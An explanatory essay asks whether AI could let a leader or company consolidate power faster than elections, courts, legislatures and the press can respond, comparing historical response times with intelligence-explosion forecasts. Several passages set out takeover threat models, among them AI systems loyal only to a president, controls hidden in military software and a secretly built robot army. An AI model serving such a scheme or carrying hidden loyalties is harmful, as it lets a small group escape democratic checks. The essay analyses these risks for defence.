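# Could AI let someone consolidate power faster than elections, courts and legislatures can respond?

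## What makes a check on power too slow?

Constitutional government relies on checks, which are institutions and procedures that can stop, reverse or punish a use of power, such as elections, courts, legislatures and a free press. Checks take time to work. A judge can sometimes halt an order within days, but a full lawsuit or the wait for the next election can last years. Some researchers worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will let a leader, a company or a small group act before these checks can respond. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds", and that it is unclear whether they will work at AI speeds.

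Suppose a president begins using AI systems that obey only the president to replace the officials who run the police and count the votes. To stop this, a newspaper has to find out, a court has to hear a challenge or the legislature has to pass a law, and then somebody has to make the president comply. Stopping a company that hides its own controls in software it sells to the army would take much the same steps. The danger in both cases is a consolidation of power, in which an actor gains enough control to ignore or abolish the checks on it. The point of no return is the moment after which the remaining checks can no longer undo it.

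Checks differ in when they apply. Some must approve an action beforehand, as when a legislature votes on a budget or a senate confirms a general. Others can interrupt an action under way. For example, a judge can grant interim relief, an order that halts the action before the court has decided the case, or an official can refuse to carry out an instruction. Others punish afterwards, through a criminal trial, a lost election or public disgrace. A single institution, such as a legislature, can do all three by refusing money in advance, cutting it off midway and impeaching the person who spent it.

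The effect of delay depends on whether a check requires approval, interrupts a plan or punishes someone afterward. A slow legislature holds up a plan that needs its approval, but only if the person behind the plan waits for the vote. If a president spends money without the vote, protection depends on whether someone can interrupt the spending. Delay then helps the president, because the spending continues while a judge considers whether to stop it. Punishment can come years later and still work, provided that the court or the electorate still has the power to impose it.

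### Response time and the point of no return

The time a check needs from start to finish is its response time, and it has three parts. A check fails on speed when

detection time + decision time + enforcement time > time to the point of no return,

with both sides counted from the moment the action begins.

Detection time runs until someone who can respond understands what is going on. In nuclear site security, for example, a sensor alarm prompts an operator to check the video and judge whether a threat exists, and the alarm does not count as a detection until someone has assessed it, according to slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2024). Politics also has a gap between alarm and assessment, and it is probably wider. Hadshar doubted that even well-connected people could easily tell ordinary collusion among business elites from a bid for permanent control.

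Decision time covers the hearing, the debate, the vote and any waiting period that the rules impose. Enforcement time runs from the decision until the actor stops or loses what it gained. If the police ignore a court's rulings, its enforcement time is in effect infinite, however quickly it decides. Detecting a violation is not enough without enforcement. Fred Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study of whether states would cheat on disarmament treaties, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a cheat unless it also expects consequences that outweigh the gain. Iklé therefore examined how the injured country could respond, from political protest to military measures that would restore the earlier balance or go beyond it.

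In a hypothetical case, if an institution takes 40 days to detect a consolidation of power, 15 to decide what to do and 20 to enforce the decision, its full response takes 75 days. That is fast enough to stop a consolidation that takes 120 days. If consolidation speeds up to 50 days, the same institution becomes too slow, even if judges decide instantly, because detection and enforcement alone take 60 days.

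The time to the point of no return is the hardest quantity to estimate, and people usually learn it afterwards. Nuclear inspectors have had to make a similar estimate in advance, of how long a state would need to turn uranium or plutonium diverted from civilian use into weapon components. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) holds that detection time should roughly match this conversion time, in a passage quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. When estimating conversion time, the agency assumes that the state already has the secret facilities, has rehearsed the process, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. It may accept slower detection in a state where it has concluded that no undeclared material exists.

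The assumption of preparation applies well to politics, since a would-be autocrat can also do much of the work before taking any step that looks illegal. But the standard itself is a poor fit, because if detection takes as long as conversion, no time remains to decide on a response or enforce it.

Someone trying to consolidate power can both delay the response and reduce the time they need. Secrecy delays detection, appeals and defiance delay enforcement, and preparation shortens the path to the point of no return. Defenders can lengthen that path with obstacles, but only if somebody is watching them. If an intruder spends an hour climbing an unwatched fence, the break-in takes an hour longer but is also noticed an hour later, so the defenders gain no time to respond.

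### Why institutions are slow on purpose

Much of the delay in government is deliberate, for reasons older than any modern constitution. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) defends prerogative, a ruler's power to act for the public good without the authority of a law and sometimes against it. Locke argued that rulers need this power because a lawmaking assembly does not always sit, is "too numerous, and so too slow" for urgent business, and cannot foresee every accident. For example, someone may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

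Locke saw a risk in letting the king of England decide when parliament met. The king was always in a position to act, while parliament, the slower power, depended on him to summon it. Locke concluded that if the two disagreed over the use of prerogative, there could be "no judge on earth" between them. He also noticed that good rulers create a danger, because their successors treat the discretion people once allowed a trusted king as a right of the office.

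Later in the book, Locke came close to the idea of a point of no return. To tell people that they may set up a new legislature after a tyrant has destroyed the old one, he wrote, is to offer relief "when it is too late, and the evil is past cure". People must therefore have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape from it. Yet his own account of how they behave makes prevention look difficult. A ruler who commands the state's force, money and offices can advance "under pretence of lawful authority", whereas anyone else who tried to change the government would have to rebel openly. And the people, as Locke described them, put up with a great deal and act only when a long run of abuses has made the ruler's design visible. He meant this to reassure readers who feared constant revolts, but it also suggests that people are slow to detect a move towards tyranny.

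*The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton's essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution, defends a deliberate difference in speed between the branches. Hamilton wanted a single president because he thought one man would act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than any larger number. In a legislature, he thought quick decisions were "oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement there promotes deliberation and restrains the majority.

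*The Federalist 62* (1788), which historians generally attribute to James Madison, makes a fuller case for a slow legislature. It argues that with a second chamber, a scheme to usurp power needs the agreement of two different bodies, when corrupting one would otherwise be enough. A second chamber also steadies a government whose single assembly might give way to "sudden and violent passions". Madison's argument against constantly changing laws applies to any plan to speed up lawmaking. Nobody can guess what the law will be tomorrow, and the shrewd and moneyed few who can follow every change gain an advantage. He granted that the complicated check of a second chamber would sometimes do harm as well as good.

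In *The Federalist 63* (1788), Madison argued that a senate could delay a measure the people demanded in anger until they had time to think again. Athens, which had no such body, condemned citizens to death one day and voted them statues the next. Madison also addressed the fear that the senate might become a tyranny. It would first have to corrupt itself, then the state legislatures, then the House of Representatives and finally the people at large, while elections kept bringing in new members. On Madison's account, slow checks are safe because usurpation is slower still, since it takes many steps and each step requires winning over a great many people.

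These essays make a good case for approving new laws slowly, but a much weaker one for responding slowly to an executive. Hamilton relied instead on the public's ability to watch one president more closely than a council, know whom to blame, and remove or punish the culprit. He also believed that a lone ruler "cannot unite so great a mass of influence" as several ambitious men acting together. That was reasonable in 1788, when a ruler's influence depended on the support of other people.

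### When only one side speeds up

A check on power becomes too slow when the events it must respond to speed up more than it does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls this kind of uneven change asymmetric acceleration. Technology can speed up a great deal, while human thought, conversation and learning hardly speed up at all, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. A uniform speedup would not by itself cause this problem. According to the paper, if every process in history ran ten times faster, the same things would happen in the same order, only on different dates.

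They offer two thought experiments. In one, the technological change of 1925 to 2025 still takes a hundred years, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, so people have about a tenth of the usual time to understand the same inventions and settle the same disputes. In the other, the whole century of change fits into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the thirteen-day nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, then lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far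 more risks".

Tom Davidson, Hadshar's colleague at Forethought, makes the same comparison from the institution's side in an interview with Selcuk Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. He imagines replaying the last century's crises with democratic governments working ten times more slowly relative to events. A decision that took a day would take ten, and a week of negotiation would take months.

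Both versions assume that political crises speed up about as much as technology does, a view that Davidson said in the interview he could not fully defend. It seems too strong as a general rule, since better research does not speed up ships already at sea, and opposing leaders still need sleep. The concern is better founded for checks that follow fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 calendar days ahead. They suggest that this rule may help explain why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced, even during a pandemic. Shortening a notice period requires changing the rule, which extra staff or computing power cannot do.

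The point about sleep matters more, because people who want to seize power have always been slow as well. They have had to recruit officers, persuade officials and wait for them to act. AI agents could remove much of that wait. An AI agent is a system that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction. In her interview, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Hadshar suggests picturing these systems as workers. One company might have millions of them working around the clock, and could add more by paying for more computing power. Anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country today needs the cooperation of many other people, and their reluctance limits what that person can do, but she expects that limit to disappear.

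If she is right, Hamilton's lone ruler can command a great mass of influence without any partners, and Madison's usurper has fewer people to corrupt. The usurper would then reach the point of no return sooner because there are fewer people to persuade, and detection would take longer because fewer people know enough to leak. Courts and legislatures would not speed up to match as long as their rules require humans to read, argue and vote.

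AI agents could also do AI research, and the most extreme forecasts rest on this possibility. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months, because each improved system is better at making the next improvement. People disagree about how far this loop would run. Davidson worries most about a loop that works through software alone. Unlike new chip factories and data centres, which are visible and take months or years to build, better algorithms need no construction. A company might also keep its strongest systems in-house to speed up its own research, so outsiders could miss the change while it was happening.

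Some routes to concentrated power depend less on speed than others. Hadshar conceded that she would expect human institutions to respond in time if change continued at its usual pace, though she does not find that pace plausible. A company would need a very large intelligence explosion before it could secretly build a robot army and take over the world. A head of state could buy military AI from several competing suppliers and make it personally loyal without an explosion that large. Hadshar argued that this would be possible if the country's institutions had already weakened and the suppliers failed to act together to prevent it.

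## How long do elections, courts, legislatures and the press take to act?

Most checks on power normally take months or years, though courts and legislatures have sometimes finished within days. The table below divides the response time in well-known cases into detection, decision and enforcement. Decision ends with the final vote, ruling or signature, and enforcement ends when the outcome takes effect. Deciding where each stage begins and ends takes some judgement, especially where investigators uncovered a secret gradually.

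| Check | Detection | Decision | Enforcement | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | Varies | Up to 4 years' wait for the vote | About 11 weeks until inauguration | Decision |
| British no-confidence vote and election, 1979 | None needed | 36 days | 1 day | Decision |
| French snap election, 2024 | None needed | 28 days | 11 days until the new assembly met | Decision |
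| Recall of California's governor, 2003 | None needed | About 6 months from approval of the petition | 41 days | Decision |
| Typical US federal lawsuit | Varies | 6.9 months to close, or 33.7 to reach trial; an appeal takes about 9.9 | Short if the loser obeys | Decision |
| Ruling against the seizure of steel mills, 1952 | Same day | 55 days | Short | Decision |
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | Nearly 7 years for events of 1964 | 17 days from publication to ruling | Publication resumed at once | Detection |
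| *Bush v. Gore*, 2000 | Same day | 4 days | 1 day | Decision |
| US force authorisation, 2001 | Same day | 7 days | Immediate | Decision |
| Patriot Act, 2001 | Same day | 45 days | Mostly immediate | Decision |
| US bank rescue, 2008 | Same day | 18 days | 25 days until the first payments to banks | Enforcement |
| Second Trump impeachment, 2021 | Same day | 38 days | None (acquittal) | Decision |
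| EU AI Act | Gradual | 3 years 1 month | 6 months to 3 years after entry into force | Decision |
| Watergate, 1972–74 | Almost 26 months | 3 days | 1 day | Detection |
| US warrantless wiretapping, 2001–08 | Over 4 years | About 2 years 7 months | Congress permitted much of it | Detection |
| Audit ruling on withheld Ukraine aid, 2019–20 | About 5 weeks | About 4 and a half months | None | Decision |

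Every response that took less than two months from start to finish followed something the public could see, such as an attack, a bank failure or a presidential order. Where officials hid what they were doing, detection alone took years, and people can't sue over an order they don't know about. But these are famous cases, not a random sample, and many of the fast responses were to emergencies, so visibility can't be the only reason they were fast.

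### Elections

Voters can remove almost any elected official, but usually only on a fixed date. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years, a president every four and each senator every six. If a president's abuse comes to light at a random moment in the term, voters wait two years on average for the next presidential election, and a president in a second term will not be on the ballot. The winner takes office on 20 January, about eleven weeks after the vote. British handovers are much quicker. Rishi Sunak lost the election of 4 July 2024, and Keir Starmer replaced him as prime minister the next day.

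Parliamentary systems can also hold elections early. President Emmanuel Macron dissolved France's National Assembly on 9 June 2024, and the French voted in two rounds on 30 June and 7 July. But Macron chose that date himself, and a leader trying to escape control has no reason to call an early election. Early elections restrain a government mainly where parliament can force one. In 1979 the House of Commons passed a motion of no confidence in James Callaghan's government on 28 March, Britain voted on 3 May, and Margaret Thatcher took office on 4 May. The change of government came 37 days after the motion, which is close to the fastest an electoral check can work.

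The United States has no snap elections, and voters cannot recall federal officials, though some states allow recalls of state officials. In California, opponents of Governor Gray Davis got permission to collect signatures in March 2003, and the state certified that they had enough on 23 July. Voters removed Davis on 7 October, and Arnold Schwarzenegger took over on 17 November. The campaign to recall Governor Gavin Newsom took about fifteen months from the approval of the petition to the vote in September 2021, which Newsom won. Collecting signatures takes up much of the time in a recall, so money and volunteers can shorten it.

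### Courts

Half of the federal civil cases that ended in the year to 30 June 2026 had lasted 6.9 months or less, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). Most lawsuits end without a trial, because the parties settle or a judge disposes of the case earlier. For those that did reach trial, the median wait was 33.7 months. The 6.9-month figure is not very stable, because a case counts toward the median only when it closes. The median was 22.5 months the year before, when the courts closed far more cases than usual and the number of civil cases over three years old fell by about half.

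A challenge to a government order seldom needs a trial, because the two sides usually agree on what the order said and argue about whether it was lawful. In Washington, D.C., where people bring many of the lawsuits against the federal government, the median time for all civil cases was 7.1 months, but the median wait for a civil trial was 66.4 months, longer than a presidential term. Where a trial is necessary, even the fastest courts need more than a year. The Southern District of Florida ranked first in 2025 with a median of 16.4 months, ahead of the Eastern District of Virginia at 17.9 (Tata, 2026, *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*).

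An appeal took a further 9.9 months at the national median in the year to March 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). The median ranged from 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit, which covers several Midwestern states, to 15.9 months in the Second, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* (2026).

Most of the time in a U.S. federal appeal passes before the case reaches the judges. U.S. Courts' *Table B-4* (2025) gives the median time for each stage in the year to September 2025. The parties took 6.0 months to file their written arguments, and the case then waited 4.4 months for a hearing or for submission to the judges. After a hearing, the judges took 3.2 months to issue their last opinion. When they decided on the papers alone, they took 0.3 months, or about nine days. The median time from the first filing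 in the lower court to the end of the appeal was 33.9 months.

Anyone trying to stop a seizure of power would ask for interim relief instead of waiting for a trial. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, printed in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, lets a judge issue a temporary restraining order before the other side has heard of the request. The applicant must give specific facts, under oath, showing that immediate and irreparable harm will come before the other side can answer. A judge can issue the order within hours. It lasts at most 14 days, but the judge can extend it for the same length of time for good cause. Federal judges used restraining orders repeatedly against the Trump administration in 2025.

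The judge must then hold a hearing as soon as possible on a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. If someone disobeys a judgment that requires a specific act, the court can hold them in contempt or appoint another person to perform the act at their expense. An order binds only the parties, their agents and people acting with them, once they have notice of it. This can all happen quickly if the applicant already knows what to put in the sworn statement, but a person who merely suspects that a company has hidden controls in military software would struggle to write one.

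The Supreme Court has occasionally finished a whole case in weeks. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a planned national steel strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. One existing law provided a way to seize property for defence, but the government called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The steel companies sued. On 30 April a district judge ordered the government to give up the mills, and the court of appeals suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard argument on 12 and 13 May, and ruled against Truman on 2 June.

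The government held the steel mills for the 55 days between President Truman's seizure and the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling against it. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress "has taken no action", according to the Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Enforcement was easy because Truman accepted the ruling. The owners got their mills back and the workers walked out for nearly eight weeks, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steel Seizure Case*.

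The courts decided the Pentagon Papers case even faster, but the public learned what the government had done only years afterwards. The papers were a secret Defense Department history of American involvement in Vietnam. They revealed that secret American raids on North Vietnam were under way months before August 1964, when Congress voted to allow a wider war. Daniel Ellsberg, who had helped write the study, began photocopying it in 1969. He gave excerpts to several antiwar members of Congress, but none would release the study, and in March 1971 he took it to *The New York Times*, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (2019). The newspaper published its first article on 13 June 1971, almost seven years after the vote.

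The government sued on 14 June and won a temporary restraining order the next day. The Supreme Court did not allow the newspapers to resume publication until 30 June, so interim court orders protected the government from the press for 15 days. A fast procedure helps whoever asks for a halt, who may be the person in power. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who dissented, complained that the *Times* had kept the documents for three months while the judges had only days to weigh the danger of publishing them.

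The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Bush v. Gore* in four days. The presidential election of 7 November 2000 depended on a very close count in Florida, where George W. Bush led Al Gore. On 8 December the Florida Supreme Court ordered manual recounts in certain counties, and Bush appealed. The next day the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to stop the recounts, and its order (*George W. Bush et al. v. Albert Gore, Jr. et al*, 2000) gave the lawyers until 4 p.m. on Sunday 10 December to file their briefs. Briefing takes about six months in an ordinary appeal. The Court ruled for Bush on 12 December, and Gore conceded on the 13th.

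Everyone involved had deadlines to meet. The chronology in *2000 Election*, from Florida's Second Judicial Circuit, shows that the electoral college was due to vote on 18 December and that Florida's legislature had prepared to name the state's electors itself if the dispute was not over by the 12th. The lawyers also knew the material already, after a month of fighting over recounts. In all three cases both sides could afford good lawyers, the disputed act was public, and the losing side obeyed. A court that had to establish hidden facts, or faced a president who ignored it, would take much longer.

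### Legislatures

Congress has passed major laws within days by skipping the steps that normally slow it down. On 12 September 2001, the day after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, the White House sent congressional leaders a draft resolution authorising military force. The leaders negotiated the wording and bypassed the committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007). On 14 September the Senate approved the resolution 98–0 and the House 420–1, and President George W. Bush signed it on 18 September.

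The negotiators had only two days, but they removed language from the draft that would also have let the president use force to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that the administration tried to extend the authority to the United States itself minutes before the Senate voted, and that he refused. The House rejected a motion that would have made the president report every 60 days on how he was using the resolution. The president's lawyers later cited the resolution as a legal basis for electronic surveillance without the approval of the special court that normally authorises it.

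The Patriot Act, which expanded the powers of police and intelligence agencies, became law on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The House Judiciary Committee approved one bill, and the next day the full House substituted the text of another and passed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act*. Members then introduced a new bill to settle the differences with the Senate. Its last major action came three days after its introduction, according to the dates in ProPublica's *H.R.3162*. The final law included one safeguard, some version of a House provision that made parts of the law expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Legislation* (2001).

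In 2008 Congress created a $700 billion fund to rescue the banks 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The House rejected the plan on 29 September, share prices plunged, and the House approved a revised version on 3 October. The Treasury paid the first money to banks on 28 October, 25 days after the law passed.

All three laws gave the executive more power or money. Congress has less often moved quickly against a president. The House impeached Donald Trump on 13 January 2021, a week after his supporters stormed the Capitol, but the Senate trial began on 9 February, after he had left office. On 13 February, 57 senators voted to convict, ten short of the required two-thirds. A legislature can act faster when the constitution lets it cancel an order by a simple vote, as South Korea's National Assembly did within hours of the president declaring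 martial law in December 2024.

Without an emergency, lawmaking takes years. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators were still working on it when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the release led them to add rules for general-purpose models. Member governments gave their final approval in May 2024, and the act entered into force that August. Its first bans applied from February 2025, almost four years after the proposal, and most other rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028.

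The US Congress has legislated on AI only in narrow areas. The Take It Down Act, for instance, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Senators introduced it in June 2024, Trump signed it in May 2025, and online platforms then had a year to set up a process for removing such images. Congress has not yet passed a law on the most powerful models, and people who want opposite things from such a law have complained about the delay. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, wanted Congress to override state rules that he thought would hold back experiments. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new federal agency that can require safety tests and protect competition.

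In *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, Hale (2026) reported in September that US lawmakers wanted to set up AI guardrails before the November midterm elections. A month after the elections, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described mandatory testing and an industry regulator as ideas people had floated. Several states had acted sooner. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will soon require them to hire independent auditors. California's law took less than nine months from its introduction in January 2025 to the governor's signature that September.

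The executive moved faster than any legislature. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspend access to its newest systems. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. It is a form of what Locke called prerogative, the executive's power to act at its own discretion. It can stop a company within days, but it leaves the decision to the branch that other checks are supposed to restrain.

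### The press and auditors

Reporters can publish news of a public event within minutes, but they take much longer to uncover secrets. In the Watergate scandal, police arrested five burglars at the Democratic Party's headquarters on 17 June 1972. *The Washington Post* linked the break-in to a wider campaign of political spying before the November election, and President Richard Nixon still won 49 of the 50 states. Americans learned of the break-in within hours but took two years to assess its significance.

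The most damaging evidence against Nixon existed almost from the start. On 23 June 1972 his recording system taped him approving a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. Investigators learned of the system in July 1973, when a former aide described it to a Senate committee, and Nixon fought to keep the tapes. The Supreme Court ordered him to hand them over on 24 July 1974. He publicly released the transcript on 5 August, and his support in Congress collapsed within days. He announced his resignation on the 8th and left office the next day. In the table, all the time up to the release counts as detection, though courts and Congress made many decisions before then to get the evidence.

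Newspapers sometimes add to the delay. In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without warrants. Reporters at *The New York Times* had drafted an article about the programme before the 2004 election, but their editors held it after officials argued that publication would damage national security. The paper published it on 16 December 2005. By then voters had given Bush a second term without knowing about the programme. In July 2008 Congress rewrote the surveillance law to permit much of this kind of interception under court supervision and to protect the telephone companies that had taken part from lawsuits.

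Histories of exposed secrets probably make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out secrets that never came out. In both Watergate and the wiretapping case, someone inside the government talked.

Inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies, have legal access to records that reporters must persuade people to share, but they too often need more than a year for a large review. The Justice Department's inspector general spent about 17 months reviewing the FBI's handling of the Hillary Clinton email case and about 20 months reviewing the bureau's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser.

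Urgent complaints from intelligence staff can reach Congress faster. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether a complaint is credible, and the director of national intelligence then has seven days to pass it to Congress. In August 2019 an official complained about a call in which Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general met the deadline, but the acting director held the complaint back, and Congress received it on 25 September, two months after the call.

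The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, must rule on disputes over government contracts within 100 days, but its other work has no such general deadline. The White House budget office formally began to withhold military aid for Ukraine on 25 July 2019, and the press reported the hold in late August. On 16 January 2020, four months after the White House had released the aid, the GAO concluded that withholding it had broken the law.

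## How fast could AI development move?

Some researchers think that if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, a year-long lawsuit could span as much AI progress as ten years would at the usual pace. Others expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Evidence from late 2026 favours the faster forecasts for progress inside AI companies, but it is a much weaker guide to how quickly anyone could turn that progress into political control.

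### How AI improves AI

AI companies improve their models in a cycle. Researchers think of a change to the training method or the data, write the code, test the idea on a small model and put what works into the next large one. AI agents already do much of this work, especially the coding. When a new model does this work better than the last one, its successor arrives sooner.

Davidson also describes loops through chip design and chip production, but the software loop can run on the chips a company already has. If a company has enough chips to run 100,000 AI researchers, and those researchers find a way to do the same work with half the computing power, the same chips can run 200,000. Davidson told Gultasli that a few hundred or a few thousand people might end up controlling such a technology.

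Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the loop could also die away. Forethought's models express these diminishing returns with a number, *r*, which Davidson explained in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026):

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency rises when an AI system needs less computing to reach the same performance. If *r* is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the efficiency. The models hold hardware fixed and start once AI has automated the research, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce.

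Suppose the first doubling takes six months in a simple version of such a model. If *r* is 2, the second takes a little over four months and the third takes three, and progress keeps speeding up until the algorithms approach a limit. If *r* is 0.5, the second doubling takes a year and the third takes two years, and progress keeps slowing. In the faster runs Davidson plots, progress accelerates sharply five to eight months after automation.

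Nobody has measured *r* under those conditions. The available estimates come from years when companies were adding chips, and some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that found this method and then scaled up would credit its researchers with a gain that came partly from the extra chips. During a software explosion there would be few extra chips, so *r* would be lower than the estimates.

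Davidson accepts this objection but thinks the correction is small. Companies probably compare models that are a year or less apart, and over that time training runs grow perhaps threefold, not a thousandfold. In another made-up example, the correction reduces a year's efficiency gain from about 3-fold to 2.5-fold. Real figures would be better evidence, and Davidson asks the companies to publish them.

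In an earlier paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden combined guesses about *r*, about the first boost from automation and about how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated a chance of about 60% that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The ten years of progress in a single year that Davidson described to Gultasli is therefore at the fast end of his own range.

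In the same interview, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at around 50% and gave roughly even odds that the software loop would escape serious bottlenecks. These estimates are consistent only if he thinks AI is almost certain to automate AI research within five years, or if he expects the chip loops to produce some of the explosions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give the software loop a roughly even chance, but they work at Forethought too, so their agreement adds little evidence.

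### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument does not depend on a software explosion, though one would strengthen it.

One analysis measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. In early 2025, it estimated that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model at a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. For example, a model cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better and faster one cost about $0.04. At the estimated rates, the number of AI workers of the same quality would grow 25-fold a year (2.5 ×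 10), while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

While AI does only a small part of the world's research, this growth makes little difference to the total. But suppose AI comes to contribute as much as all human researchers together. A year later, the human contribution would have grown by 4% and the AI contribution 25-fold, so the total would be 13 times as large.

Progress would speed up less than 13-fold, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Using an economic model that allows for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or nearly a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and no software feedback loop starts, but AI research effort still grows fivefold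 a year, or about ten million-fold over ten years. That is about a thousand times what is needed even after they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

That margin is less secure than it looks because it consists only of extra thinking. If a drug trial has to follow patients for a year, ten million more researchers cannot shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the overall pace is an average, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could keep it high even if medicine made no progress. Researchers with that much time to think would also design better experiments and get more from old data.

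The reply holds for average progress, but political control depends on progress in particular fields. A century of progress in mathematics would not produce a robot police force, but it might considerably improve hacking or the sifting of intercepted messages, where researchers can test most ideas on a computer. The decade in question also begins only when AI matches human research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within the next two decades and possibly much sooner.

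### Why it might be slower

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of an explosion. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. The need for safety slows adoption further where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

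Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, both skills that a would-be autocrat would value.

Much of this could be true even if the software loop runs. Hospitals and ministries may take years to adopt a new model, but the loop only requires adoption by the company that built the model, which has the skill and a strong motive to use it at once. The comparison with electricity is therefore a better argument against rapid change in society than against rapid change inside an AI company.

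Within the company, the main limit is experiments. Researchers need them to test ideas, but they use chips that the company also needs for training and for paying customers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses a simple model of this limit in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, a hundredfold increase in labour alone speeds up the discovery of better methods only tenfold. On this view, a software loop is possible, but limited computing power would slow it considerably.

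The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Davidson does. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, he argued that computing power and data are bottlenecks for AI progress, and doubted that automating researchers would be enough to set off an explosion.

### What companies and evaluators found in 2026

The best evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using an index that combines scores on many tests.

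METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. So the acceleration came from people working with AI, before the full automation that Forethought assumes in its models.

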